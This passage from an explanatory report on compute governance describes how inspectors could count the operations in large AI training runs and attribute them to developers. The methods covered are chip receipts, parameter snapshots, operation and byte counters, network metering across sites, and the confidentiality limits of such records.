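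Adding chips' receipts together after an all-reduce would overcount their operations. Suppose two chips each perform 5 operations and exchange their results, so both receipts show 10. If each chip then performs 5 more, both receipts show 15 and their sum is 30, but the chips have performed only 20 operations. The receipts therefore have to separate shared history from new work. Ansari says a more recent version of the design prevents this double counting.

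Receipts would work even if chips joined or left during the run, and they would give each of sixteen separate models its own count. But they require new hardware on every chip involved. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a prototype made from standard parts, at under $5,000 per unit. The prototype was not meant to meet all their security requirements.

### Snapshots of the model

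Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to link a chip to a particular training run using the model parameters in the chip's memory. At random times, the chip would save a copy of the parameters and record a hash of the copy, a short code that would almost certainly be different for any other data. The developer would keep a transcript of the training process, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector could then check whether the process in the transcript would have produced the saved parameters.

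If a chip stores only part of the model, a snapshot has the same limitation as a byte count. Shavit notes that the inspector wouldn't know the other parts' values or even how many there were. The transcript supplies this information because it describes the whole run. It also lets the inspector calculate compute from the parameter and token counts, without knowing how many chips took part.

Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s and uses some of them at peak speed to perform 10^25 operations in 30 days. That takes about 3,900 chips, or 3.9 percent of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, 95 percent of those chips will have saved at least one after 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.7 percent chance of providing evidence of the run, and examining about 62 chips gives an inspector a 90 percent chance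 of finding some.

A snapshot from early in a run proves little, since the developer could have stopped before the threshold. Shavit's calculation therefore applies to runs of at least twice the threshold, whose second half provides the evidence. Chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell which jobs should produce snapshots, so some chips would have to be exempt until someone found a way.

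To choose chips at random, the inspector needs a list of all the chips the developer owns. Shavit would get it by tracking chips from the factory, since only a few companies make them. The list shows how many chips are still unaccounted for, but not which chips worked together.

Scher and Thiergart describe how a data center could use this to prove that no large run took place. It would keep a register of what its chips did, let inspectors verify some entries, and show that the remaining chip-hours were too few for a violation. In the example, 16,384 chips provide 9.8 million chip-hours in 25 days. At an H100's peak speed, 10^25 operations take about 2.8 million chip-hours, so inspectors would have to verify at least 7 million, or 72 percent of the total. Each verified job would also have to be too small to be a violation itself. Scher and Thiergart think this would be hard to show with most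 methods of classifying workloads. Rerunning part of the work would require a data center that both sides trust.

### Adding up operations instead of bytes

Once the inspector knows which chips took part, their operation counters give the total number of operations directly. The inspector doesn't need to know the number of parameters, the batch size, the number format or how the developer divided the model. The counters include only the work the chips did, so the gap between stored and active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model doesn't matter. If the inspector's list of chips includes those that generate answers for reinforcement learning, the total includes their work too.

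Gradient bytes can't replace the operation count, because they don't depend on the amount of text. But the operation total can be too high, since it includes recomputation and any tests unrelated to the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore treats hardware measurements as an upper limit on a workload's compute. An inspector could subtract the recomputation if the developer disclosed how much of the forward pass the chips ran twice.

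Byte counts can also help check the developer's account. Suppose the developer reports a 70-billion-parameter model, 33.6 trillion tokens, full sharding, 2-byte values and one micro-batch per step. Dividing the operation total by six times the token count gives 70 billion parameters. For a model of that size, the byte counter should show about 420 GB per chip per step. If it showed 210 GB, the model size or one of the reported settings would have to be wrong.

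Network traffic can serve the same purpose if gradients make up enough of it. *MonkeyTree* (2026) compares the traffic that enters the network when 128 chips train Llama 3 70B or GPT-3. Gradient and parameter exchanges are 7.5 times as large as pipeline transfers for Llama and 29.4 times as large for GPT-3. In the earlier estimate for Llama 3 405B, the two were roughly equal on the smaller cluster, so the inspector can't assume that gradients make up most of the traffic.

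The timing of the bytes may also show which chips trained together. Chips that exchange gradients have to wait for one another, so their steps stay aligned for the whole run. Nothing keeps separate runs aligned, so a run just 0.1 percent slower than another would be 36 minutes behind after 25 days. An inspector with accurate clocks and a timed counter on every chip could probably sort the chips into runs this way, without recording which chip sent data to which. But simultaneous steps would be weaker evidence than a record of transfers, because two runs could happen to go at the same speed for a while.

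### Runs spread over several sites

All these methods become harder to apply when a run uses more than one data center. Each site may have a different owner, network operator or national regulator, who can list only the local chips. O'Gara and colleagues report that developers are strongly interested in combining smaller clusters in different places. They expect that counting the clusters in a run would be harder than finding the boundaries of a single cluster.

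A meter on a site's outside connection could help, because the same formula applies to sites as to chips. Suppose each site has a complete copy of the 70-billion-parameter model and the sites sum their gradients in a ring at every step. With g sites, each site sends 2(g − 1)/g × M per step.

| Sites in the run | Sent by each site per step |
|---|---|
| 2 | 140 GB |
| 3 | 187 GB |
| 4 | 210 GB |
| 10 | 252 GB |

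Since a run would normally have only a few sites, an inspector who knew the model's size could easily tell two sites from three. The meter still wouldn't show how many chips each site had, because a site with 1,000 chips would send as much data as one with 10,000.

Cloud providers already meter data entering and leaving their clusters, and *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests using this data to find out whether outside machines took part in a run. The observation period has to be long enough to include a transfer between sites. If the sites in this example synchronized every 500 steps, the transfers would be 36 minutes apart. A one-minute sample, like the one Jiang and colleagues used, would probably miss them and make each site look like a separate run.

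### What the records reveal about the developer

An outsider can learn little about how a developer trains its models from a byte counter on one chip, but much more from records that group chips into runs. Jiang and colleagues' system uses traffic alone to work out the number of machines and how the model is divided, which they say customers on shared platforms keep private. Competitors could use grouped records to learn how large a developer's runs are, when they start, and how efficiently the chips work.

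Software logs can be even more sensitive. The tool in *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* has an option to save the data that chips exchange, which during training includes gradients and sometimes parameters. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, points out that governments could require cloud providers to obtain and disclose more than usage and billing data, even though providers promise their customers confidentiality.

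Whoever groups the chips doesn't have to pass on the details. A cloud provider could analyse the traffic itself and report only the number of chips and operations in each run above a certain size. In Shavit's proposal, the inspector receives hashes instead of the parameters and training data, although checking the hashes without seeing the originals requires a secure procedure that both sides accept. Petrie and colleagues would have the secure processors report only that a model with a given hash took fewer than a certain number of operations. A regulator could check this against a legal threshold without learning how many chips the developer used.
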